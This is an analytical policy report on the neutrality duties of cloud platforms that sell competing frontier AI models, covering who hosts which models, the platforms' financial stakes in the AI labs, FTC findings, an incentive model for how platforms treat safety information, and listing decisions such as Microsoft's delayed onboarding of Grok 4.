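# Neutrality duties of cloud platforms that host rival frontier AI models

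## How cloud platforms came to sell competing AI models

A cloud platform is a company that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The three big American ones, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell access to AI models, many of them made by competitors. A business that wants to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, can buy access from Anthropic directly or through any of the three platforms, which list Claude alongside their own models. In the second case, the platform stands between the company that made the model, which knows most about how it fails, and the customer, who has to decide whether it is safe to use. A neutrality duty would oblige the platform to apply the same rules to comparable models, whatever its interest in them. This report covers the rules for safety information.

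A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a lab is a company that trains one. In late 2026 the frontier models on sale included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each cloud platform sells models through a model marketplace, which is both a catalogue and a service for running the models. Amazon's is called Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google Cloud's is the Model Garden. Microsoft counts over 1,900 models in Foundry, and Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* gives a figure of over 200 for Google. Most of these models are small or specialised and far less capable than frontier models.

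### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer has built software that summarises accident claims and runs it on Amazon's cloud. The software sends the text of each claim to Bedrock, using the credentials the insurer already has for Amazon's other services. Bedrock checks that the insurer may use the chosen model, say Claude, and passes the text to a copy of it. The copy computes a reply, a step engineers call inference. Bedrock returns the reply to the insurer's software and adds the cost to the insurer's bill.

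Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, operates all of these systems and processes the data, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS may also run automated checks for activity that breaks its own rules or those of the lab, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Anthropic ordinarily sees none of the insurer's text. AWS tells Bedrock customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic or any third party, but its data-retention documentation includes an exception for certain models, which are available only to customers who let AWS keep their requests and replies and share them with the lab.

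On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the insurer would write similar code, but Anthropic would run the service that answers the request. The software sends the request to an Azure address with Azure credentials, and the charge appears on the Azure bill. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions of the service. In one, Anthropic runs it on Azure's machines, an option for some of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. In the other, Anthropic runs it on its own infrastructure, the only option for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's safety systems flag suspicious content for Anthropic to review. Even when the text stays on Azure's machines, the scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure.

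If someone tries to misuse the insurer's software, AWS is best placed to notice when the software runs on Bedrock, and Anthropic is best placed when it runs on Foundry. A rule requiring platforms to pass on what they know about misuse would therefore cover different information on each platform, even for the same model.

### Who signs the contract and who runs the machines

In the simplest case, the platform sells a first-party model, meaning one its own company trained, such as Amazon's Nova or Google's Gemini. The customer contracts with the platform, which also runs the machines.

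A platform-sold model is made by another lab but sold by the platform under the platform's own contract. Microsoft calls these "Direct from Azure" models. It hosts and supports them, guarantees a level of service, and reviews them internally against its responsible AI standards. They include OpenAI's models and Grok, from Elon Musk's lab xAI.

In a third-party listing, the marketplace offers the model under the lab's terms, and the platform disclaims responsibility for it. The vast majority of models in Microsoft Foundry's catalogue, including Claude, are listed this way. According to Microsoft's documentation, the providers typically validate these models themselves, which affects what customers learn about safety.

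Third-party listings vary in who runs the model, so the table gives them two rows.

| How the model is sold | Whose terms the customer accepts | Who runs the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The platform's | The platform | Gemini on Google Cloud |
| Platform-sold | The platform's, sometimes with extra terms for the model | The platform | Grok on Foundry; Alibaba's Qwen on Bedrock |
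| Third-party listing, platform-run | The lab's | The platform | AI21 Labs' models on Bedrock |
| Third-party listing, lab-run | The lab's | The lab, on the platform's machines or its own | Claude on Foundry |

The Bedrock examples come from AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which lists the seller of each lab's models. The categories are not clear-cut in practice, since AWS is the seller of Qwen but still classes it as "Third-Party Content" with additional terms.

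Microsoft hosts most of the partner models that customers reach through an interface it manages, and it processes the data. Claude on Foundry is an exception. Microsoft says that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor and SLA provider", meaning that Anthropic also guarantees the service. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Anthropic is the seller too. Yet Microsoft directs customers who need help with Claude to Microsoft Support.

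How customers accept these contracts varies by platform. On Foundry, a customer deploying Claude for the first time sees the marketplace terms and must click to accept them. On Bedrock, using one of AI21's models counts as agreeing to AI21's licence. AWS has also retired the page where customers requested access to models, so they can generally start calling one without further setup, though the licences are still available to read. This saves developers time, but it also removes a step at which a customer might have read the lab's terms and warnings.

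### From exclusive deals to shared shelves

For years, the main obstacle to buying every leading model in one place was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It required developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. Microsoft advertised this exclusivity on a catalogue page with a collection called "Azure OpenAI models exclusively available on Azure".

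The exclusivity restricted where OpenAI could sell its models more tightly than where it could buy computing power. By July 2025 OpenAI was buying capacity from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as well as Microsoft (Reuters, *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity*, 2025). Google was supplying OpenAI with computing power more than a year before Google's own customers could buy OpenAI's frontier models through Google.

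In February 2026 Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI that included an investment of up to $50 billion and a jointly built service for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks. Microsoft and OpenAI said at the time that nothing had changed between them. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* relays press reports that Microsoft executives thought the planned service breached Microsoft's exclusivity deal with OpenAI, and that Microsoft considered legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. On 27 April Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised contract that ended Azure's exclusive rights.

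OpenAI's frontier models reached Bedrock the next day as a limited preview. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, as part of the launch, but Axios and The Decoder reported that customers could use GPT-5.4 immediately and would get GPT-5.5 later. AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) that they could reach the models through the Bedrock services they already used and count the cost towards their existing AWS commitments.

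Google followed six months later. On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models were coming to the Model Garden, which gave it deals with all three platforms. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) describes an invite-only test of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which approved customers could use for development and internal testing but not in live products. OpenAI said general availability would follow in the coming weeks. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but neither company had said who operates the service day to day, so it is unclear which row of the table they belong in.

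Claude was available on all three platforms almost a year before OpenAI's frontier models. Amazon and Google were already selling it when Microsoft added it to Foundry in November 2025. Since then Anthropic has moved towards running Claude itself wherever customers buy it. AWS customers can choose between Bedrock and a separate service that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Google Cloud added a similar option in October 2026 and kept its Google-managed version, according to *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026).

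xAI's Grok entered Foundry in 2025, when Microsoft announced that Grok 3 would join the models it sells directly. Gemini has travelled least. Google describes itself as the only hyperscale cloud, meaning one of the handful of very largest, to offer all three leading closed models. Since Amazon and Microsoft both sell Claude and OpenAI's models, the one they lack must be Gemini. The exception outside Google is the database and cloud company Oracle, which sells Gemini as part of a managed service, as Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partner* advertises.

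A cloud platform can make money by selling a rival's model. Large customers often promise a cloud company a certain amount of spending in advance, and purchases of other labs' models can count towards it. Someone who buys GPT-6 Astra through Google still pays Google for storage, data services and security. The analyst Mike Leone read the October deal this way in an interview for *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026). He did not expect it to hurt Gemini much, though Gemini "now has to win those customers with OpenAI sitting right next to it". The platform's interests therefore conflict, because it earns something whichever model the customer picks but may earn more from some models than from others.

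### What counts as safety information

Safety information means test results, known weaknesses, safeguards, incidents and changes that bear on whether a model may cause harm. Much of it first appears in the system card, the lab's own report on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Customers are more likely to see the platform's description of the model on its catalogue page than the system card.

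- **A test result.** Testers send a model a set of harmful requests and count how often it complies. The resulting share is the attack success rate, and an insurer choosing between two models for a public chatbot would want to see it for both.
- **A safeguard and its gaps.** For many language models, Microsoft by default filters out hateful, sexual and violent content and content about self-harm. Customers can switch the filter off. It also does not apply when they call the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, unless they add it themselves.
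- **A withdrawal.** Google's preview offered GPT-6 Astra beside the newer GPT-6.1 Sol because OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, as Digital Matters notes. A customer comparing version numbers would have reason to ask why.
- **A change in support.** Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 22 January 2027 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4.5 and warns that models on their way out are likely to be less reliable. The date applies only where Anthropic operates the service. Bedrock and Google's own version of Claude follow separate schedules, so a customer there may go on using a model that the lab has stopped serving.

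### Three meanings of neutrality

People who call for neutral platforms may want different things. One is equal access to the marketplace, which means any lab can get its models listed on the same terms as any other, with comparable fees, timing and placement. A lab shut out of a catalogue would complain that it lacked this access.

Neutrality can also mean independence from the labs. An independent platform would own no part of any lab and train no competing models. None of the three platforms meets that standard, since all hold stakes in labs whose models they sell and all have models of their own. Securosis, a security research firm, uses the word in a related sense. It argues that Bedrock's whole value lay in being a "neutral place" between customers and labs, where the lab never saw the customer's data, and that AWS gave this up when it began to require data sharing. The criticism is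 fair for the models that require sharing but too broad for Bedrock as a whole because, according to AWS's documentation, turning on the sharing mode does not send data to the lab for every model.

Equal treatment of safety information, the subject here, does not require a platform to be independent of the labs whose models it sells. A platform may own part of a lab and still ask every lab for the same test results, show them in the same place, and warn customers equally fast when something goes wrong. If Google required an attack success rate from OpenAI before listing a GPT model, it would have to produce one for Gemini too, and publish it even if Gemini did worse. Google will still know far more about a model it trained than about one that another company runs on its own machines, so a workable duty has to govern what a platform asks for and what it does with the answers.

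Such a duty can conflict with equal access. A platform might refuse to list any model without a current system card and test results for the exact version on sale. The rule would apply to every lab, but a large lab with a testing department could meet it easily, while a small lab may not be able to and would lose its place in the catalogue. Waiving the rule for the small lab would restore equal access, but customers would then be comparing a well-documented model with one they know almost nothing about. A platform could also abuse the rule to delay a rival by demanding extra tests on the pretext of safety.

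## What the platforms own, earn and learn from the labs

A platform that demands extra safety tests from a rival lab may be acting out of caution or protecting an investment, and customers can judge which only if they know the platform's financial interests. A platform earns a margin when a customer buys a lab's model through its marketplace. It also rents computing power to the lab, often under a contract with a minimum spend, and may own shares in the lab.

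### Stakes and contracts

The table gives the main deals as of late 2026, with each platform's first-party models in brackets. Most of the Amazon figures come from Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Anthropic's commitment to AWS and Google's option to buy shares come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), an article on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock-market listing. OpenAI's planned Azure purchases come from 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and its deal with Anthropic come from the companies' announcements in October and November 2025. The oldest figures come from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US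 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

| Platform (own models) | Lab | Platform's investment | Lab's spending commitment | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova, Titan) | Anthropic | $18bn, plus a facility of up to $20bn | At least $110bn through April 2036 | Reported; terms not public |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15bn, plus $35bn on conditions | $138bn | Unclear |
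| Microsoft (Phi, MAI) | OpenAI | $13.75bn by October 2024; roughly 27% of the lab in October 2025 | $250bn on top of earlier purchases | Yes; included in the $24.1bn Microsoft booked in fiscal 2026 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5bn pledged | $30bn | Unclear |
| Google (Gemini) | Anthropic | $2.55bn by January 2025, plus a $10bn option | At least $3bn by January 2025 | Reported; terms not public |

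Amazon had paid $15 billion in cash for OpenAI preferred stock by the end of March 2026, out of an investment of "up to $50 billion". A letter agreement dated 27 February covers the remaining $35 billion (Amazon, 2026). Amazon can buy those shares at any time, and must buy them once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. The agreement lapses if Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028. If Amazon buys after a listing, it pays the same price per share as it did for the first batch, so it already stands to gain or lose on $35 billion of stock that it does not yet own.

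In the first quarter, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to the $38 billion it had already promised to spend with AWS. That includes about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, starting in 2027, according to Amazon's results for the quarter.

Amazon appears to have invested $18 billion in Anthropic. It put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. After March 2026 it invested another $5 billion and took an option to invest $5 billion more. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) reports $10 billion invested over the whole second quarter, so Amazon seems to have used the full option.

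Amazon also agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic, less anything Amazon invests under the option. Anthropic can draw on this money only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and gives Amazon notes or shares in return. Amazon is thus financing one of its largest customers. FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for a related arrangement, in which a lab must spend much of a platform's investment on that platform's cloud.

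Google's row is the least up to date. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. The minimum owed to AWS and the $30 billion for Azure make up less than a fifth of that. Google is a major supplier, so it can probably expect far more than the $3 billion reported in January 2025.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is better documented than the contract behind it. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to the annual report cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That figure combines revenue-sharing payments with OpenAI's other business with Microsoft, so it does not show how much Microsoft earns from each OpenAI sale. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop,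 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the following quarter, about 11% of the total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

### How a lab's valuation becomes a platform's profit

A platform can report a profit on its shares in a lab without selling them. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors at a valuation of $183 billion. Amazon received no cash but had to revalue its holding because of the new price. It reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion, according to GeekWire's *Amazon's Anthropic investment boosts its quarterly profits by $9.5B*.

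The gains have since grown. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon gained $12.3 billion from a rise in Anthropic's stock price and $4.5 billion from converting some of its notes into shares. Together these made up about 42% of Amazon's pre-tax profit. Another Anthropic gain lifted second-quarter earnings to $5.75 per share, and S&P Global (2026) advised readers to judge the business by its operating income. In the third quarter, earnings fell to $1.89 per share. Amazon (2026) reported lower net income than a year earlier, mainly because the earlier quarter had included the $9.5 billion gain. Operating income rose over the same period from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion.

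At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $74.2 billion, more than nine times what it paid. News that damaged confidence in Claude could therefore hurt Amazon's reported profit as well as its sales on Bedrock.

Cloud marketplaces such as Bedrock supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, EconoTimes reports. A platform can noticeably raise Anthropic's sales by presenting Claude favourably, and if it owns part of Anthropic, it shares in the gain.

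### What the FTC staff found

The FTC study is the best public source on what these deals contain, because the agency could demand documents that the companies would not have published. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions in writing even when it has no particular law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide the agreements, the reasons for them, internal analyses of their effect on competition, and details of any influence the platforms had over the labs.

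The companies supplied material until September 2024, and staff published their findings in January 2025. The findings cover three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff blacked out or anonymised confidential details, so they often write that "at least one" platform did something without naming it. They took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

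Staff found that the platforms held significant equity in the labs and some rights to share their revenue. Press reports had described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, including on sales the labs made directly to customers. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one of the partnerships. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. One platform had concluded that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

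**Influence.** A platform can influence a lab even if its shares carry no votes. At least one partnership let the platform's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the platform advance notice of important decisions. Staff added that these rights varied, as did how much the platforms had used them. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. When it gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI, and that regular meetings would strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

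Some contracts also covered release timing. One platform described asking its partner lab for parity in models, updates, features, prices and marketing. In at least one case, the lab effectively could not release a new model through its own service before the model launched on the partner platform's cloud.

**Information.** The partnerships gave platforms access to the labs' models, technical specifications, and methods for developing, testing and deploying models. Engineers sometimes worked inside the partner company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one platform received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. At least one could see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

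Platforms acknowledged, at least internally, that what they gained from the labs had competitive value. One platform saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Another document described the risk that a platform would end up "cloning" its partner's research. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work.

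AI models run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were in short supply during the study. One platform complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking and hoarding a disproportionate share. In 2023 another document described a growing number of startups that the platform could not serve because they needed GPUs in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. One developer told reporters that access to AI servers was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or payment in advance.

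These passages show that small labs went without chips while large customers had them, but not that a platform put a startup behind its partner in the queue because of the investment. FTC staff said that a platform might limit other labs' access to favour its partner, but they raised this as something to watch. A platform with no stake in any lab might also prefer a large customer with a long contract.

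Staff listed many kinds of information that passed between the companies, but because the study was about competition, they did not say whether platforms saw unpublished safety results or learned of dangerous flaws before customers did. Access to a lab's testing processes makes both plausible.

### The commissioners' objections and what has changed

Two FTC commissioners supported publishing the facts but objected to staff's interpretation of them. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by Andrew Ferguson, wrote that the study gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than anyone had before. She dissented from its fifth section, where staff discussed how the deals might affect access to chips and talent, the cost of switching clouds, and the use of sensitive information. She also shared concerns Ferguson raised in a separate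 statement.

Holyoak wanted future work to examine a different danger, that contracts between platforms and labs might contain design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see, without the public knowing. Her concern was free speech, but the same point holds for safety. A contract could require a lab to add a safeguard or allow it to leave one out, and customers would not know about the term.

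The dissent shows that the commissioners agreed on the contracts' terms but not on whether those terms were worrying. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after Holyoak's statement.

FTC staff put total investment across the three partnerships at more than $20 billion, but Amazon alone has now invested at least $33 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI. Azure has lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Microsoft each have a deal with both labs. The worry that a platform would favor its one partner over all other labs fits the market less well than it did in 2024. A platform that has invested in several labs has less reason to disparage any of them and more reason to want customers to feel comfortable with all of them.

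### What a platform learns before its customers do

A platform that runs a model on its own machines usually needs a working copy before launch so that its engineers can install it and check that it performs properly. If the contract calls for the model to appear on the platform as soon as the lab releases it, the engineers have to do this while the model is still secret, which means the platform's staff can test it before any customer can. When the lab runs the service, as Anthropic does on Foundry, the platform may have no copy and may depend on what the lab chooses to share.

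After launch, the platform learns from misuse. On Bedrock, AWS can detect patterns across many customers' accounts. If dozens of accounts began sending the same trick question that gets Claude to explain something it shouldn't, the insurer from the earlier example would see nothing unusual in its own traffic. AWS, however, would ordinarily have evidence of a weakness in a rival's model before the rival did.

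Platforms also know which models customers use. FTC staff found that at least one platform compared the use of its own models with that of other labs' models and based business decisions on the results. They noted that a platform may have such data on every lab in its catalogue, whether or not it has invested in that lab. The catalogues have grown. In its third-quarter results for 2026, Amazon listed new Bedrock models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The volume of text Bedrock processed had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year.

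Platforms get some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A platform can therefore learn of a problem as a model developer while its cloud business is selling the affected model.

### What limits the use of that information

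Very little is public about the limits on how platforms use what they learn from the labs. In a blog post released with the study, FTC staff asked how platforms share information between the teams that build models, make investments and run the cloud, but did not answer the question. Neither the published study nor Amazon's notes on its deals with Anthropic and OpenAI describe a contract term that would stop a platform's own developers from using what its cloud staff learn about a rival. The contracts may well include such terms, since labs have good reason to ask for them, but customers and competitors cannot check.

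The promises that platforms publish mostly protect someone other than the labs. For example, AWS limits how it shares Bedrock customers' data with labs, which protects a customer such as an insurer from Anthropic. Those limits don't protect Anthropic from Amazon's Nova team.

Having separate teams for investments and cloud deals may not be enough either. One company in the FTC study had said publicly that different people decided on the investment and negotiated the lab's cloud spending. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one platform listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership.

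A complete information barrier would be a bad idea. If Bedrock's abuse team finds a prompt that defeats Claude's safeguards, it should tell Amazon's Nova team quickly, because the same prompt may work on Nova. It would be a problem, however, if Amazon fixed Nova, told its salespeople that Claude is unsafe, and left Claude's customers to find out for themselves. A sensible rule would let the teams share the warning but restrict what each may do with it, and would require the platform to tell the affected lab no later than it tells its own sales staff.

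### A small model of the incentives

A little algebra shows which way the money pushes. It describes motives only, and whether platforms act on them is a matter for evidence. Let *m* be the platform's margin on a dollar of model sales, *s* the share of the lab it owns, and *v* the amount that a dollar of sales adds to the lab's value. When a customer moves a dollar of spending from lab B to lab A, the platform gains:

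(mA − mB) + (sA·vA − sB·vB)

The first bracket is the difference in margins. The second is the difference in what happens to the platform's shares. If a customer gives up lab A's model altogether and buys nothing in its place, the platform loses:

mA + sA·vA

Suppose a platform hosts models from labs A and B and keeps 30 cents of every dollar customers spend on either. Investors value both labs at five times their yearly sales, so an extra dollar of yearly sales adds $5 to either lab's value. The platform owns 15% of A and 5% of B. A dollar spent on A's model is worth 0.30 + 0.15 × 5 = $1.05 to the platform, and a dollar spent on B's is worth 0.30 + 0.05 × 5 = $0.55. Each dollar that moves from B to A is therefore worth 50 cents more to the platform, although it keeps 30 cents either way.

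This gives the platform a reason to favour lab A. It might give A's good test results more space on the catalogue page, or be quicker to publish a warning about B. The platform also has a reason to play down the risks of every model it sells, because it loses money when an alarmed customer abandons a project, whichever lab the customer had chosen.

The next table keeps the same invented margins and valuations and changes only the stakes.

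| Stake in A and B | Gain when $1 moves from B to A | Loss when $1 leaves A | Loss when $1 leaves B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | $0.50 | $1.05 | $0.55 |
| 10% and 10% | $0.00 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| None | $0.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

Equal stakes in the two labs remove the platform's reason to favour A. But the platform still loses 80 cents whenever a customer gives up on AI models, which for lab B's customers is more than it lost before. Even a platform that owns no shares loses its 30-cent margin, as any seller does when it loses a customer.

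The two biases therefore affect different kinds of safety information. A platform with equal stakes in the labs can warn customers that model A leaks private data without losing money, provided they switch to model B in the same marketplace. It has much less reason to publicise a weakness that all its models share, such as a tendency to obey hostile instructions hidden in a web page, because customers might then buy none of them. A neutrality duty that only compares how a platform treats different labs would not prevent this, since a platform that plays down every model's risks equally is treating the labs the same.

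Owning equal percentages of two labs can also leave a platform with a reason to favor one of them. Suppose the platform owns 10% of each lab, but a dollar of sales adds $8 to lab A's value and only $4 to lab B's. The platform then gains 0.10 × ($8 − $4) = $0.40 for each dollar of sales that moves from B to A. A difference in margins would have a similar effect. The platform owns all of a first-party model, so *s* is 1. With the original figures, a dollar spent on that model would be worth $5.30 to the platform, far more than the 40-cent difference between labs A and B. By this calculation, OpenAI should worry more about Google's interest in Gemini than about its stake in Anthropic.

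Outsiders can estimate *s·v* even though companies rarely publish their exact percentages. The platform's share, *s*, is the value of its holding divided by the value of the lab. If an extra dollar of sales adds as much value as the average dollar, *v* is the value of the lab divided by its yearly sales. The lab's value cancels out when the two are multiplied, so *s·v* is the value of the holding divided by the lab's yearly sales. At the end of March 2026, Amazon's Anthropic holding was worth about five times its $15 billion of OpenAI stock. Unless Anthropic's sales were at least about five times OpenAI's, Amazon had more to gain from a dollar spent on Claude than from one spent on OpenAI's models. The other $35 billion of OpenAI shares would narrow the gap.

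The model adds the gain on shares to the margin, which overstates the importance of the shares. The gain happens once and exists only on paper until the platform sells, while the margin arrives in cash every year the customer stays. The model also leaves out customers who switch from Bedrock to buying Claude directly from Anthropic. Amazon loses only the margin on them, because its Anthropic shares still benefit. The labs' spending commitments are missing too. A lab owes that money whether or not it makes another sale, but it has to stay in business to pay, so the platform has another reason to want the lab's sales to hold up.

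The largest omission is the cost of being caught. Suppose a warning about model A would drive away $1 million of yearly sales, which at $1.05 per dollar costs the platform $1.05 million. If the platform says nothing, there is a 5% chance that the flaw causes a public disaster, costing the platform $30 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of silence is then $1.5 million, so publishing the warning is cheaper. Silence becomes cheaper if the chance of disaster falls to 2%, or if the contract passes most of the damage on to the lab or the customer. Clauses in which a platform disclaims responsibility for a third-party listing therefore affect its incentives as much as the shares it owns.

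## Deciding which models to list, delay or restrict

A platform's interest in a lab can affect which models its customers get to compare. The platform can list a model on its release day, hold it back for months of testing, or offer it only to approved customers. Microsoft has done all three since 2025.

### From the lab's offer to the catalogue

Either the lab or the platform can initiate a listing. In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, personally pressed his engineers to quickly add R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and xAI's Grok 3 to Foundry. The platforms don't publish the offers they receive, so outsiders cannot tell which labs they turned away.

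The platform and the lab then sign a contract, which would include any demand for test results. These contracts are mostly confidential on all three platforms. The terms for customers are public, but they govern what a customer may do with a model and don't disclose what the lab had to prove about it. For example, Microsoft requires Grok's users to accept xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI can enforce against them directly.

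The next step is to review the model for security and safety. For security, Microsoft scans its most prominent models for malware, tampering and backdoors (hidden functions an attacker could exploit), according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. A model can pass that scan and still explain how to make a bomb, so safety reviews look for this kind of behaviour, often through red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harmful things it will do.

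The platforms have published more about safety reviews of their own models than about reviews of other labs' models. Microsoft (2023) promised that outside experts would red-team any new and highly capable model Microsoft trained, and that it would refer customers to OpenAI's red-team results for OpenAI's models. Neither promise covered models from labs such as xAI. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves the release of Google's models. Neither document gives a test that another lab's model must pass, or a score it must reach, to enter the catalogue.

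Many models then go through a preview, a trial period before they become generally available to all customers. Anyone on Foundry could try Grok 3 free for two weeks, but OpenAI's models stayed in limited preview on Bedrock until June 2026, and Google previewed them by invitation only. A platform may also exclude whole regions. When Microsoft began adding Grok to its Copilot office assistant in September 2026, it left out customers in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association. The notice quoted in *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) gives no reason. These announcements explain who can join a preview, but not which test results would end it or keep a model in it.

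Retirement is the most transparent step, at least on Bedrock. In *Claude Mythos Preview*, AWS commits to keeping that Anthropic model until at least 7 April 2027, a year after its launch. Amazon also sets retirement dates for its own models, and eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) covers several that are close to theirs. These dates help customers plan for routine replacement, but they don't show what discovery would make Amazon withdraw a model overnight.

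### Grok 4 on Azure

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed its instructions for the Grok chatbot on the social network X, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Days later, Elon Musk introduced Grok 4.

Microsoft was preparing to launch Grok 4 on Foundry when Grok's posts about Hitler alarmed people inside the company. Microsoft spent July red-teaming the model, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025), a report for The Verge. One of Warren's sources called some of the early red-team reports "very ugly". By 7 August Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a handful of customers. It refused to give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson.

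The phrase "very ugly" comes from one anonymous source speaking to one reporter. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, repeats Warren's account without adding evidence. But it fits Microsoft's later decision to wait until 29 September, almost three months after xAI released Grok 4, to open the model to all Foundry customers.

In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had worked closely with xAI "over the last month" on responsible design and had put the model through safety tests and compliance checks. It turned its content filter on by default, warned customers that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model", and promised to keep hardening the model and to disclose new safety scores. The announcement refers readers to the model's catalogue page for more on safety, but it does not mention the July tests or explain what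 had worried Microsoft then and what had changed since.

Foundry had three other Grok models by then, including two versions of the cheaper Grok 4 Fast. Microsoft did not say whether those three had gone through the same tests.

The table compares Grok 4 with earlier listings. The timings come from Warren and from Foley's *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). The information on testing comes from Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* and *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), the Grok 4 announcement, and a 2023 account of Microsoft's work with OpenAI.

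| Model | Wait between release and listing | Testing Microsoft described | Safety results in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | A few days | Red teaming, automated checks of behaviour, security reviews | None |
| Grok 3 | Unclear; listed in time for Microsoft's Build conference | None | None |
| Grok 4 | Almost three months | Safety tests and compliance checks | None; more promised |
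| OpenAI's models | Usually none | Joint review with OpenAI before release | Varies by model |

Microsoft may have listed OpenAI's models on the day of release because it had already finished reviewing them. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, and their teams prepared records of a model's risks for it, including the results of adversarial testing. Microsoft reported that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. A same-day listing alone therefore doesn't show that Microsoft was lenient with OpenAI.

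R1 is harder to explain this way. Microsoft described its testing of the model as "rigorous", but it had only days after the release to do it. Automated red teaming can send a model thousands of hostile requests in that time, though a team of human experts would get much less done. Without the results, a customer cannot judge whether Microsoft listed R1 because it did well or because Microsoft was in a hurry.

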